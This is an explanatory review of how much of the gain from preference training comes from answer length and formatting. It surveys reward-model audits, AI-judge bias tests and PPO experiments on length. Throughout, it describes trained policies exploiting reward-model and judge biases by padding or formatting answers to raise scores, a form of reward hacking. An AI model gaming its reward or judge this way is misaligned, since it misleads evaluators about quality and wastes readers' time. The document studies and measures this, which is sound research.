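# How much of the gain from preference training is answer length and formatting

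## How preference training works and where answer length enters

Developers build a chat assistant in three stages. They train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, fine-tune it on example answers, and then adjust it using judgments of which of two answers is better. The last stage is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually report that it clearly improves the model, meaning that people, or AI systems used in their place, pick the new model's answers over the old model's more than half the time.

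Preference judgments tend to favour longer answers and answers with more lists, bold text and headings. After preference training, a model usually scores better and writes more, and it is not obvious how much of the better score comes from the extra writing. Answering that requires some technical background, which is easiest to explain by following one prompt through the process.

### From two answers to a reward

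Suppose a user asks how to stop cut apples from turning brown. The model has been fine-tuned on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and is here called the starting model or SFT model. It can produce many different replies because it draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution. One reply might be two sentences: "Put the slices in cold water with a squeeze of lemon juice. The acid slows the reaction with air." Another might restate the question, add a heading, spread the same content over three bullet points with bold labels, and close by repeating the advice. The second reply is four times as long and adds no facts.

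A person or a model then judges which answer is better. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a public Nvidia dataset for which three to five people compared each pair of answers. They rated the pair on a scale from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and justified the rating in a sentence or two. Other datasets use GPT-4 as the annotator. This is cheaper, but Wang and colleagues point out that the labels then reflect GPT-4's bias toward its own answers and those of models trained to respond similarly. Both methods produce preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, with one answer marked as the winner.

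A reward model turns many such pairs into a score for any single answer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI study that set the pattern for much later work, built theirs by taking the starting model and adding a final layer that outputs one number. They fitted it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

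$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. A gap of zero means a coin toss, and a gap of one point means that raters should pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, a conversion that Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, OpenAI's work on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, give for their own reward model. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, with y⁺ the winner and y⁻ the loser, and so widens the gap wherever the raters agreed.

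The *WebGPT* raters annotated individual claims and rated answers on support, relevance and coherence, but Nakano and colleagues used only the final verdict to train the reward model, and merged "much better" with "better". The training data therefore shows which answer won but not why. Any pattern that separates winners from losers will lower the loss, and length is an easy one to learn.

### From a reward to a new model

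The classic next step uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model in training, called the policy, begins as a copy of the starting model. It generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that scored above expectation. The quantity it maximizes is

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

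with π the policy and π_SFT the starting model. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model learned. They had grounds for the worry: when they optimized harder and harder against an early reward model, raters at first liked the summaries better, then liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference.

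Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximizes the PPO objective exactly is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. Read backwards, this means that every policy implies a reward, β log(π/π_SFT), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels the constant, so the implied rewards can go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula:

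$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Training raises the ratio of the winning answer's probability to the losing answer's above its value in the starting model. The updates are strongest on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order, and they weaken as the margin in favor of the winning answer grows.

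Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws n answers from the starting model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This takes more computation per answer, but in *WebGPT*, raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, while reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward reached 58%. Best-of-n also stays closer to the starting model. Its KL divergence from that model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 nats (units of natural logarithm) for n = 64, compared with 14 nats for the larger PPO policy of Stiennon and colleagues.

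Figures like 68% are win rates, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats a baseline's. Nakano and colleagues count a tie as half a win, so 50% means parity. Careful human comparisons are slow (theirs took about ten minutes each), and much later work uses an AI judge, a language model that gets the prompt and both answers and picks one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used twelve simulated annotators running on OpenAI models, with 500 test prompts per task, and warned that this judge might have a length bias. The raw win rate does not correct for such a bias. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) notes that the standard win rate on AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark with an AI judge, does not penalize length, which is why there is also a length-controlled version.

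### Four places where the long answer can gain

The two answers in the apples example have the same content, so an ideal training process would rate them equally or rate the short one higher. A real process can rate the long one higher because of errors at any of four points.

Answer length can first enter through the rater. Headings and bullet points can make an answer look careful, and the rater's written instructions may also favor longer answers. The *WebGPT* raters had five criteria in descending order of priority, with additional helpful information third and the amount of irrelevant information last, except in extreme cases. In the summarization study, conciseness was fifth of six qualities, again with more weight towards the top. Both orders are reasonable, but under either one an answer risks more by leaving something out than by being too long. Suppose, for illustration, that raters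 pick the long answer in 62 of 100 pairs like this one.

A reward model that fits those labels will score the long answer about half a point higher, since σ(0.5) is 0.62. It can also favor length more than people do. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then asked other people and the reward model to choose between the original and the edit. When the edit made the summary longer, the humans and the larger reward model both chose it 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, humans still chose it 76% of the time, but the reward model chose it only 66% of the time (the appendix figure; the main text has 62.6%). The edits were all meant as improvements, so it is hard to attribute the reward model's lower rate to the quality of the shorter summaries.

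The training objective then maximizes the preference for long answers rather than reproducing it at 62%. With β at 0.05, the value in the final runs of the summarization study, a half-point reward advantage multiplies the odds of the long answer over the short one by e^(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000, at the exact optimum. If the starting model chose the long form one time in ten, the optimal policy would almost always choose it. Real runs stop well before that optimum but move in the same direction. Best-of-n has a similar effect because it selects the highest-scoring answer. Among 64 draws from that starting model, at least one is long 99.9% of the time, and a long answer wins when content is equal.

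The KL penalty is a weaker safeguard here than it looks. *How RLHF works, part 2*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, observes that models have enough parameters to change a great deal while still satisfying the constraint on the data where developers measure it.

In DPO, length also enters through the objective itself. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so raising every token's probability by 1% adds about 1.2 to the implied log-ratio of a 120-token answer and only 0.3 to that of a 30-token answer. Small per-token changes can therefore widen the margin more when the preferred answer is long. The same arithmetic pushes long rejected answers down harder, which suggests that the sum mostly amplifies whatever length preference the training pairs already have. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) instead treats length bias as a structural vulnerability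 of DPO-like objectives that appears on prompts unlike the training data. It cites earlier work in which longer sequences accumulated disproportionately more KL divergence.

The last place answer length can enter is the judge that scores the finished model. If the judge favors the longer answer as often as the raters in the example did, a policy that has learned only to write the longer answer will beat its starting model 62% of the time. That is higher than the 58% that reinforcement learning achieved with *WebGPT*. Readers therefore can't tell from the win rate alone whether a model's answers got better or just longer.

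This final point matters more than the other three because a judge that shares the bias hides faults in the labels, the reward model and the objective. An unbiased judge would expose such a fault through a disappointing win rate, whereas a biased judge rewards it, so further optimization raises the win rate. Holding out data doesn't solve the problem. Nakano and colleagues tracked progress with a second reward model, trained on a separate portion of the comparisons. Such a model can show that a policy has exploited noise in the first one, but not a bias that runs through all the raters' judgments, because it has learned the same bias. The overlap is closer still when one AI model both labels the training data and judges the results. According to Interconnects, GPT-4 typically picked the winners in the popular open datasets of 2024, with a known bias towards length and its own style. Training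 then made such text more probable, and a judge from the same family will tend to favor it.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People often conflate three claims about answer length: that preference training makes answers longer, that length explains the measured gain, and that the added length is worthless. Accepting any one of these claims doesn't require accepting the others.

Studies since 2020 have found fairly consistently that preference training makes answers longer. Stiennon and colleagues reported that year that their models had learned to write longer summaries, even though the task capped them at 48 tokens. On news articles, which the models had not trained on, the average summary grew from 127 characters before human feedback to 175 after it. Singhal and colleagues list *WebGPT* (2021) among the earlier works in which outputs grew, and remark that the field had largely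 dismissed the growth as an artifact of PPO. In their own PPO runs, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on the *WebGPT* questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions and from 59 to 94 in conversation. The effect persists with newer methods. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that response length rose rapidly during RLHF until the developers added a control for it.

Measuring how much length contributes to the gain requires estimating what the win rate would have been if both models had written equally long answers, which token counts alone cannot show. The summarization study made an early attempt by statistically adjusting for length. The adjustment lowered raters' preference for the larger model's summaries over human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over its supervised counterpart,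 in a task that tightly capped summary length.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant with length control raised the same model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark with an AI judge, from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. A large measured gain evidently does not require longer answers. However, the layout of the answers may have changed even though their length did not, and an AI judge may reward that too.

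Decomposing a win rate can't show whether the extra length is useful to readers. Even if length explained the whole gain, the gain could still be real if the added text told people something they wanted to know. In the summarization study, the models improved most on coverage, the share of a post's important information that the summary conveyed. The extra text could also waste readers' time even if length explained none of the gain. Singhal and colleagues, whose findings reflect poorly on RLHF, still allow that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize, since longer answers can be more informative.

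## What raters, AI judges and reward models favour in paired answers

Researchers can check raters, AI judges and reward models for a bias towards long or heavily formatted answers without training a policy, using only pairs of answers and a record of which one won. Some audits compare the winners and losers in existing pairs on features such as word count and the use of lists or bold text. This describes real answers but mixes the effect of length with the effects of everything that tends to accompany it. Other audits edit an answer to change a single feature, then check which version wins. This isolates the feature, but the edited text may read unlike anything a model would write unprompted. The two methods lead to opposite conclusions about whether people prefer longer answers.

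### Word counts of winners and losers

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted words in several public preference datasets. In about 50,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160, making the preferred answers 20% longer. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared answers from 258 models with a fixed set of GPT-4 answers, winners averaged 325 words and losers 239, a 36% difference. In UltraFeedback, a training dataset that GPT-4 also labelled, preferred answers averaged 198 words and the others 175, a 13% difference.

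Zhang and colleagues conclude from these 2024 counts that GPT-4 favours longer answers more than people do. The counts are compatible with that but don't establish it, because the datasets contain different prompts and answers. The gap on AlpacaEval also depends partly on which models developers chose to enter. GPT-4 labelled both AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, yet the gap is nearly three times as large in one as in the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instructions may explain this difference. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 graded instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the answer with the higher average grade won. In the other datasets, the judge only chose the better answer.

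Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked at 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models are trained on. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn to favour lists from such labels, just as it can learn to favour length.

Counts of how often raters pick the longer answer mix a preference for length with a preference for content, because longer answers usually contain more. Suppose a third answer to the question about cut apples also recommends an airtight box. A rater who picks it over the two-sentence answer for that useful tip still adds to the count of wins for longer answers. Formatting has a similar problem. If the stronger models of 2024 also used more lists, a voter who cared only about substance would still have picked answers with lists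 more often than not. A larger sample would measure the combined effect more precisely but would not separate its causes.

### Removing the formatting and keeping the words

For their second test, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from seven open models, selected those with a given feature, and removed the feature to make 200 pairs per feature with the same wording. They then calculated the win rate of the version with the feature under each judge or reward model, where 50% means no preference.

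| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% |

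Almost every reward model preferred bold text, but the win rate for answers with emojis ranged from 15% to 97% across models. Reward models of that period evidently did not share the same formatting preferences. Zhang and colleagues trace several of the differences to training data, and in separate training runs they deliberately produced such preferences with a small number of biased pairs. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX fine-tuned on data meant to remove other biases. After this fine-tuning, the preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

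These figures measure how far preferences depart from indifference, and a preference for formatting is a fault only if the formatting doesn't help the reader. Bullet points can make a sequence of steps easier to follow, and removing a link removes a source. No people judged the edited pairs, so the test doesn't show whether 89.5% for bold is far above human preference or close to it. The test also leaves out length, because an answer can't be shortened while keeping all its words.

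### Padding, and what people make of it

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the effect of length and collected human judgments for comparison. They had GPT-4o answer 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, rewrite each answer to make it longer without changing anything else, and then shorten the long version. They compared the two rewrites, rather than the original and one rewrite, so that any quirks GPT-4o introduces when rewriting would appear in both. Three paid raters judged each pair, and the majority choice was used. The same procedure produced pairs that differed in structure, jargon, vagueness or flattery, though the questions for vagueness and flattery came from other sources.

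People chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while four reward models trained on the Skywork data chose it 60.1% of the time on average. The reward models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about as often. Human and model verdicts differed on roughly 15% of the structure pairs, the lowest rate among the five features.

People preferred longer answers in the Arena counts but shorter ones in the rewritten pairs. Both findings can be right, because the longer answer in the Arena often has more useful content, while the extra words in the rewritten pairs are mostly padding. If people dislike padding, at least part of the 20% gap in the Arena must come from the content of the longer answers, but neither study shows how much.

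The rewriting also changes more than length. In the paper's example, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a longer one containing the phrase "muscular fortification through resistance training". A rater who rejects that sentence may object to the jargon rather than the length. The long version also adds a few details, such as exercising for at least 30 minutes a day, which improve it even as the jargon makes it worse.

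The raters often disagreed with each other too. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement on length, counting a two-to-one vote as two thirds and a unanimous vote as one. The raters were therefore unanimous on about one length pair in six, compared with two in five for structure. They probably do prefer the shorter version overall, since the longer one won only 33.7% of the time, which is well below half even for a sample of about 100 pairs. But the majority vote on any single pair is a noisy standard for judging a reward model.

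The same study tested three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Taken together, their choices differed most from human choices on length and vagueness. A developer who replaces human raters with judges like these would therefore reward padding that people tend to reject.

### When the longer answer is wrong

A preference for padding does more damage when it outweighs an error. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested for this with correct and incorrect answers in matching styles. For general questions, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then a version with factual errors, and people checked both. For mathematics and programming, they sampled many answers and used known solutions and automatic tests to sort right from wrong. Another set covered safe and unsafe replies. Each answer came in three forms: a concise summary, a detailed plain text, and the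 detailed text with Markdown headings, lists and bold.

Three correct and three incorrect versions give nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them, both answers have the same style, so accuracy shows whether the reward model can recognize the error. In another three, the correct answer is more elaborate, so a bias towards elaborate answers raises accuracy. In the remaining three, the incorrect answer is more elaborate, and the reward model has to favour substance over style. A model that is equally accurate in all three groups has no style bias on this test, even if it is poor at finding errors.

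Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, among the best reward models of late 2024, averaged 70.1% accuracy over all comparisons, but its accuracy was 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing, where style favoured the incorrect answer. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false. Adding just a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the false sentence to 4.66. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead corresponds to a preference of only 54% for the false sentence, but best-of-n sampling would always pick it over the correct one.

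The hard comparisons are more extreme than most that occur in training. Among general questions, the concise correct answers averaged 40 tokens, while the detailed incorrect ones averaged 406 in plain text and 489 with Markdown. The concise version is a summary, so it omits true and possibly useful material along with the padding. A reward model that scores the long answer higher may be rewarding that material and missing the error, which is a serious fault but not quite the same as rewarding length. *RM-Bench* can show that style and detail together outweighed correctness in 2024, but it separates Markdown from plain text more cleanly than it separates length from information.

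### Newer reward models

Reward models have changed since then, partly because their developers now select training data with length bias in mind. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared four recent reward models, including the top model on the RewardBench2 leaderboard, with a 2023 model based on the DeBERTa network. They measured the rank correlation between answer length and reward across the answers in RewardBench2, on a scale from −1 to 1. Before they applied their own correction, it was 0.611 for the older model and ranged from 0.267 to 0.465 for the newer ones.

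The newer figures are lower but far from zero. They pool answers to different prompts, so some of the correlation may arise because certain prompts call for long answers and those answers also tend to score highly. Training and best-of-n sampling, however, compare answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of several hundred AlpacaEval prompts, the correlation within a prompt had an average size of only 0.10 across the five reward models. The pooled figures therefore overstate how strongly length affects selection. Still, if lengths and scores are roughly normally distributed, choosing the best of 64 answers with a correlation of 0.10 shifts the average length by nearly a quarter of a standard deviation.

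Their edited test used grade-school mathematics, where an answer can be lengthened without changing whether it is correct. For each problem they took an incorrect solution averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The older DeBERTa model did so 49.5% of the time with the normal-length solution, which is about chance, and 83.7% of the time with the padded one. A benchmark whose correct answers happened to be longer would therefore have overstated the model's ability to identify correct solutions.

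All four newer models moved in the opposite direction. The Allen Institute for AI's model fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the correct solution was padded, and the three Skywork models lost between 7.5 and 14 percentage points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by developers trying to remove length bias. The human raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also disliked padding, so the models' penalty for it may partly be an improvement. But in this test the shorter answer is wrong, and a reward model that prefers it for its length is making a mistake. Some of the drop could also come from clumsy writing in the padded solutions, which an 8-billion-parameter model produced.

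A reward model's scores can thus correlate positively with length across real answers even though the model penalises padding, so a single number can't capture its "length bias". A developer who measured only the correlation would conclude that the newer models still overrate length, while one who ran only the mathematics test would conclude that they underrate it.

Surface features other than length and formatting also affect scores. When Fein and colleagues added an admission of uncertainty to the start of a correct answer, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. They also found that rewards varied with how closely a text resembled the typical output of particular language models. This link was weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. A comparison that holds length and formatting fixed can therefore still reflect a preference for confident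 wording or a familiar style, so any remaining gain isn't necessarily due to substance.

### AI judges that disagree about padding

An AI judge may favour a long answer because of its length or because it is more complete. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses two sets of pairs to separate these explanations. In 50 expansion pairs, the longer answer elaborates on the shorter one without adding facts, averaging 178 words against 64. In 25 truncation pairs, a full answer averaging 485 words is paired with the same answer cut off at about 40% of its length. A judge that favours only length will pick the longer answer in both sets, while one that favours content will pick the full answer over the truncated one and show no preference in the expansion pairs.

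Soumik reports the expansion and formatting results as the share of verdicts for one side minus the share for the other. The table shows them as win rates, so 50% again means no preference.

| AI judge | Expanded or otherwise longer answer | Markdown over plain prose | Full answer over truncated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 72% | 70% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 88% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 86% | 100% |
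| GPT-4o | 48% | 55% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 84% | 100% |

All five judges usually recognized completeness, but they differed on padding. Padding alone would give a policy a 72% win rate with Llama as the judge but no gain with GPT-4o or Claude, so two developers using different judges could train identical models and report very different improvements.

With only 50 pairs, the sampling error on each length figure is about seven percentage points, which is too large to establish small differences. Claude's 44% is compatible with indifference, while the preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clear. The pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of them the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the original as the longer answer. The tests ran between April and June 2025, so the results may not hold for later judges.

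How often a judge prefers the longer answer also depends on its prompt. Soumik tried a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and ran it once with the answers in each order. The longer answer's win rate rose from 44% to 57% with Claude as the judge, and from 48% to 64% with GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human verdicts, the same procedure raised Claude's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5%. A prompt can therefore make a judge agree with people more often overall while also making it favour longer answers more.

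Markdown had a larger and more consistent effect than length. Four of the five judges favoured it strongly even after Soumik reversed the order of the answers to cancel any preference for the first one shown. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the Markdown version every time, but on creative writing Claude was evenly split and GPT-4o leaned towards plain prose. Soumik acknowledges that headings and lists may help with technical material, in which case some of this preference is justified.

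Two annotators, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs to see whether people share the preference. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, against 73% to 97% for the four judges that favoured it strongly. If those figures are right, most of the judges' preference would be a bias. But in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj and colleagues, raters chose the structured version nearly as often as the reward models did. That study had many more raters, and Soumik's two annotators agreed on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce. The edits also differed, since Bharadwaj and colleagues asked for more structure, while Soumik's study asked for Markdown or plain prose. The appendix to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* mistakenly repeats the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure, so readers can't tell exactly how plain the plain versions were.

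The evidence that AI judges and reward models can overrate padding is firmer than the evidence that they overrate formatting, because people in the audits preferred the less padded answers. On formatting, the two human samples differ by around 30 percentage points, so the size of the bias depends on which sample better represents the people who will read the answers.

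## Training experiments that separate length and formatting from other gains

Audits can show that a reward model overrates long or heavily formatted answers, but not how much a policy gains from that during training. A policy might not exploit a bias that looks large in edited pairs, or it might get most of its reward from a small one. To measure the gain, researchers have to train policies and change one part of the process at a time.

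Singhal and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2023, revised in 2024, using Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. They ran PPO separately on three datasets. The first, WebGPT, has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. The second, Stack, has 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange websites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner. The third, RLCD, has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies and used no raters. A language model wrote both replies, and the reply written under an added instruction, such as one to be unhelpful, counted as the loser.

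### Dividing the reward gain by answer length

Average reward can rise during PPO in two ways. Answers of a given length can score higher than before, or the policy can write more answers of the lengths that already scored well. To separate these, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the two models' average rewards within each bucket. They then averaged the differences, weighting each bucket b by n_b, the number of answers in it from both models, out of N in total:

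$$\text{NRG}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

They call the result the non-length reward gain (NRG).

Suppose there are only two buckets, short answers and long answers. Training raises the average reward from 0 to 0.1 for short answers and from 1 to 1.1 for long ones, and the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%. The overall average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.9, a gain of 0.7. The gain within each bucket is only 0.1, so a seventh of the total gain comes from something other than length.

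The real figures were as follows.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Non-length share with a stronger KL penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |

The bottom row shows a second WebGPT run, which Singhal and colleagues did with three times the KL penalty. In the first run, PPO lengthened answers so much that few of the trained model's answers fell into the same length buckets as the starting model's, and the comparison depends on those few. The higher penalty kept the average at 120 tokens rather than 230, which gave more overlap. The non-length share rose to 15%, but the total gain was only 0.20, so the gain within buckets was still about 0.03.

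Stack looks better partly because its answers had less room to get longer. They already averaged 203 tokens before PPO, and generation stopped at 256. Singhal and colleagues add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

These percentages divide up the reward model's scores, which are not the same as anyone's judgment of the answers. They also count gains from added content as length gains, because an answer that scores higher by including a second relevant fact moves to a longer bucket. The 2% on WebGPT means that the policy hardly learned to write higher-scoring answers of the same length, but the other 98% was not necessarily padding.

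### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO without a learned reward model. The reward was 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|, where len(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. This reward depends only on length and is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens. Only the KL penalty discouraged nonsense, by penalizing text that the starting model would be unlikely to produce.

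For comparison, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. Their simulated annotators then compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the starting model. The table gives the win rates, with average answer length in tokens in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with a learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
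| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the length-only reward did as well as the learned one on every dataset. For these models and this judge, using thousands of preference labels gave no measurable advantage over counting tokens. However, the two kinds of policy were not compared directly, and policies that beat a weak opponent equally often may still differ in quality.

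The longest-of-eight baseline shows that the judge did not simply pick the longer answer. On WebGPT, the baseline's answers were 23 tokens longer than those of the length-trained policy, but they won 48% of comparisons while the policy's won 56%. On RLCD, they were 19 tokens longer and won 52%, compared with 64% for the policy. Removing the KL penalty also made answers on these two datasets longer but lowered their win rates. On Stack, all the methods ended up with similar lengths and win rates, so those results don't show whether the judge was responding only to length.

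Singhal and colleagues suspect that much of the gain came from the KL penalty. Repetition is an easy way to lengthen an answer, but repetitive text is improbable under the starting model and so incurs a large penalty. A policy that has to write longer answers while avoiding that penalty may learn to be more descriptive. This is a hypothesis, and the baseline may also be poor, since the longest of eight random answers sometimes just rambles.

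The WebGPT win rates did not rise in proportion to answer length. The length-trained policy reached a 56% win rate with answers averaging 18 tokens longer than the starting model's, while ordinary PPO reached 58% with answers averaging 130 tokens longer. Most of ordinary PPO's extra text therefore added very little to its win rate, even though the judge may favour long answers.

Later papers often cite the experiment for a stronger conclusion than it supports. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, presents it as a case where an apparent quality gain is mostly a gain in length rather than content. Singhal and colleagues showed only that rewarding length is enough to produce most of the gain in win rate. The policy may still have changed the content of its answers to earn that reward, and the weak results of the longest-of-eight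 baseline suggest that it did.

### Restraining length during PPO

If a policy gains mainly by writing longer answers, restraining answer length should remove much of the gain. Singhal and colleagues tried four ways to restrain length while keeping the learned reward model. They tripled the KL penalty, subtracted a length penalty from the reward, replaced overlong answers in each training batch with other answers, and rescaled rewards by their running mean and standard deviation.

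On WebGPT, two training runs kept most of the improvement from ordinary PPO with about a fifth of the added length. With rescaled rewards, the policy averaged 128 tokens and won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, whose answers were almost twice as long. Replacing overlong answers gave an average of 127 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The starting model won 42% against the same opponent.

On the other two datasets, Stack and RLCD, every restrained policy that trained successfully lost to ordinary PPO, winning 41% to 46% of comparisons. The length penalty worked only on RLCD, and replacing overlong answers worked only on WebGPT. Each failed to raise the reward on the other two datasets. Singhal and colleagues interpret these failures as a sign that PPO relied heavily on length, although a badly tuned penalty can also stop a policy from learning. In every successful run, answers were still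 longer than the starting model's.

### How the reward model learns to track length

None of the changes to PPO stopped answers from getting longer, so Singhal and colleagues examined the reward models. They sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward within each set. The correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack.

The labels favour longer answers far less strongly than this. The longer answer won 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 63.1% of the RLCD pairs and 59.6% of the Stack pairs. If lengths and rewards are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.72 means that the longer of two answers gets the higher reward about 76% of the time. The 55.7% and 76% figures come from different sets of answers, but the WebGPT reward model seems to have strongly amplified a slight tendency in the labels.

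An obvious remedy is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer and the shorter answer won equally often. The results differed sharply between datasets:

- On WebGPT the correlation fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. It had apparently learned little besides length.
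- On RLCD the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length no longer predicted the winner in the training data.
- On Stack the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy dropped from 70% to 61.9%, so the reward model had learned something other than length.

The policy trained with the balanced Stack reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. This is direct evidence that preference training can make answers both shorter and better, at least according to a judge.

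The 256-token limit complicates the comparison. Ordinary PPO's answers on Stack averaged 257 tokens, so most must have hit the limit, and several published examples break off mid-sentence. The judge may have preferred the balanced policy partly because it finished its answers. But that can't fully explain the Stack result, because another policy with answers just as long as ordinary PPO's beat ordinary PPO 58% of the time. That policy's reward model had trained on extra pairs that ranked a losing answer to the right question above a winning answer to a different question. These pairs teach relevance, and they lowered the correlation with length without lowering accuracy. The improvement on Stack seems to come more from a better reward model than from any particular answer length.

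Neither remedy worked everywhere. On RLCD, both policies won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

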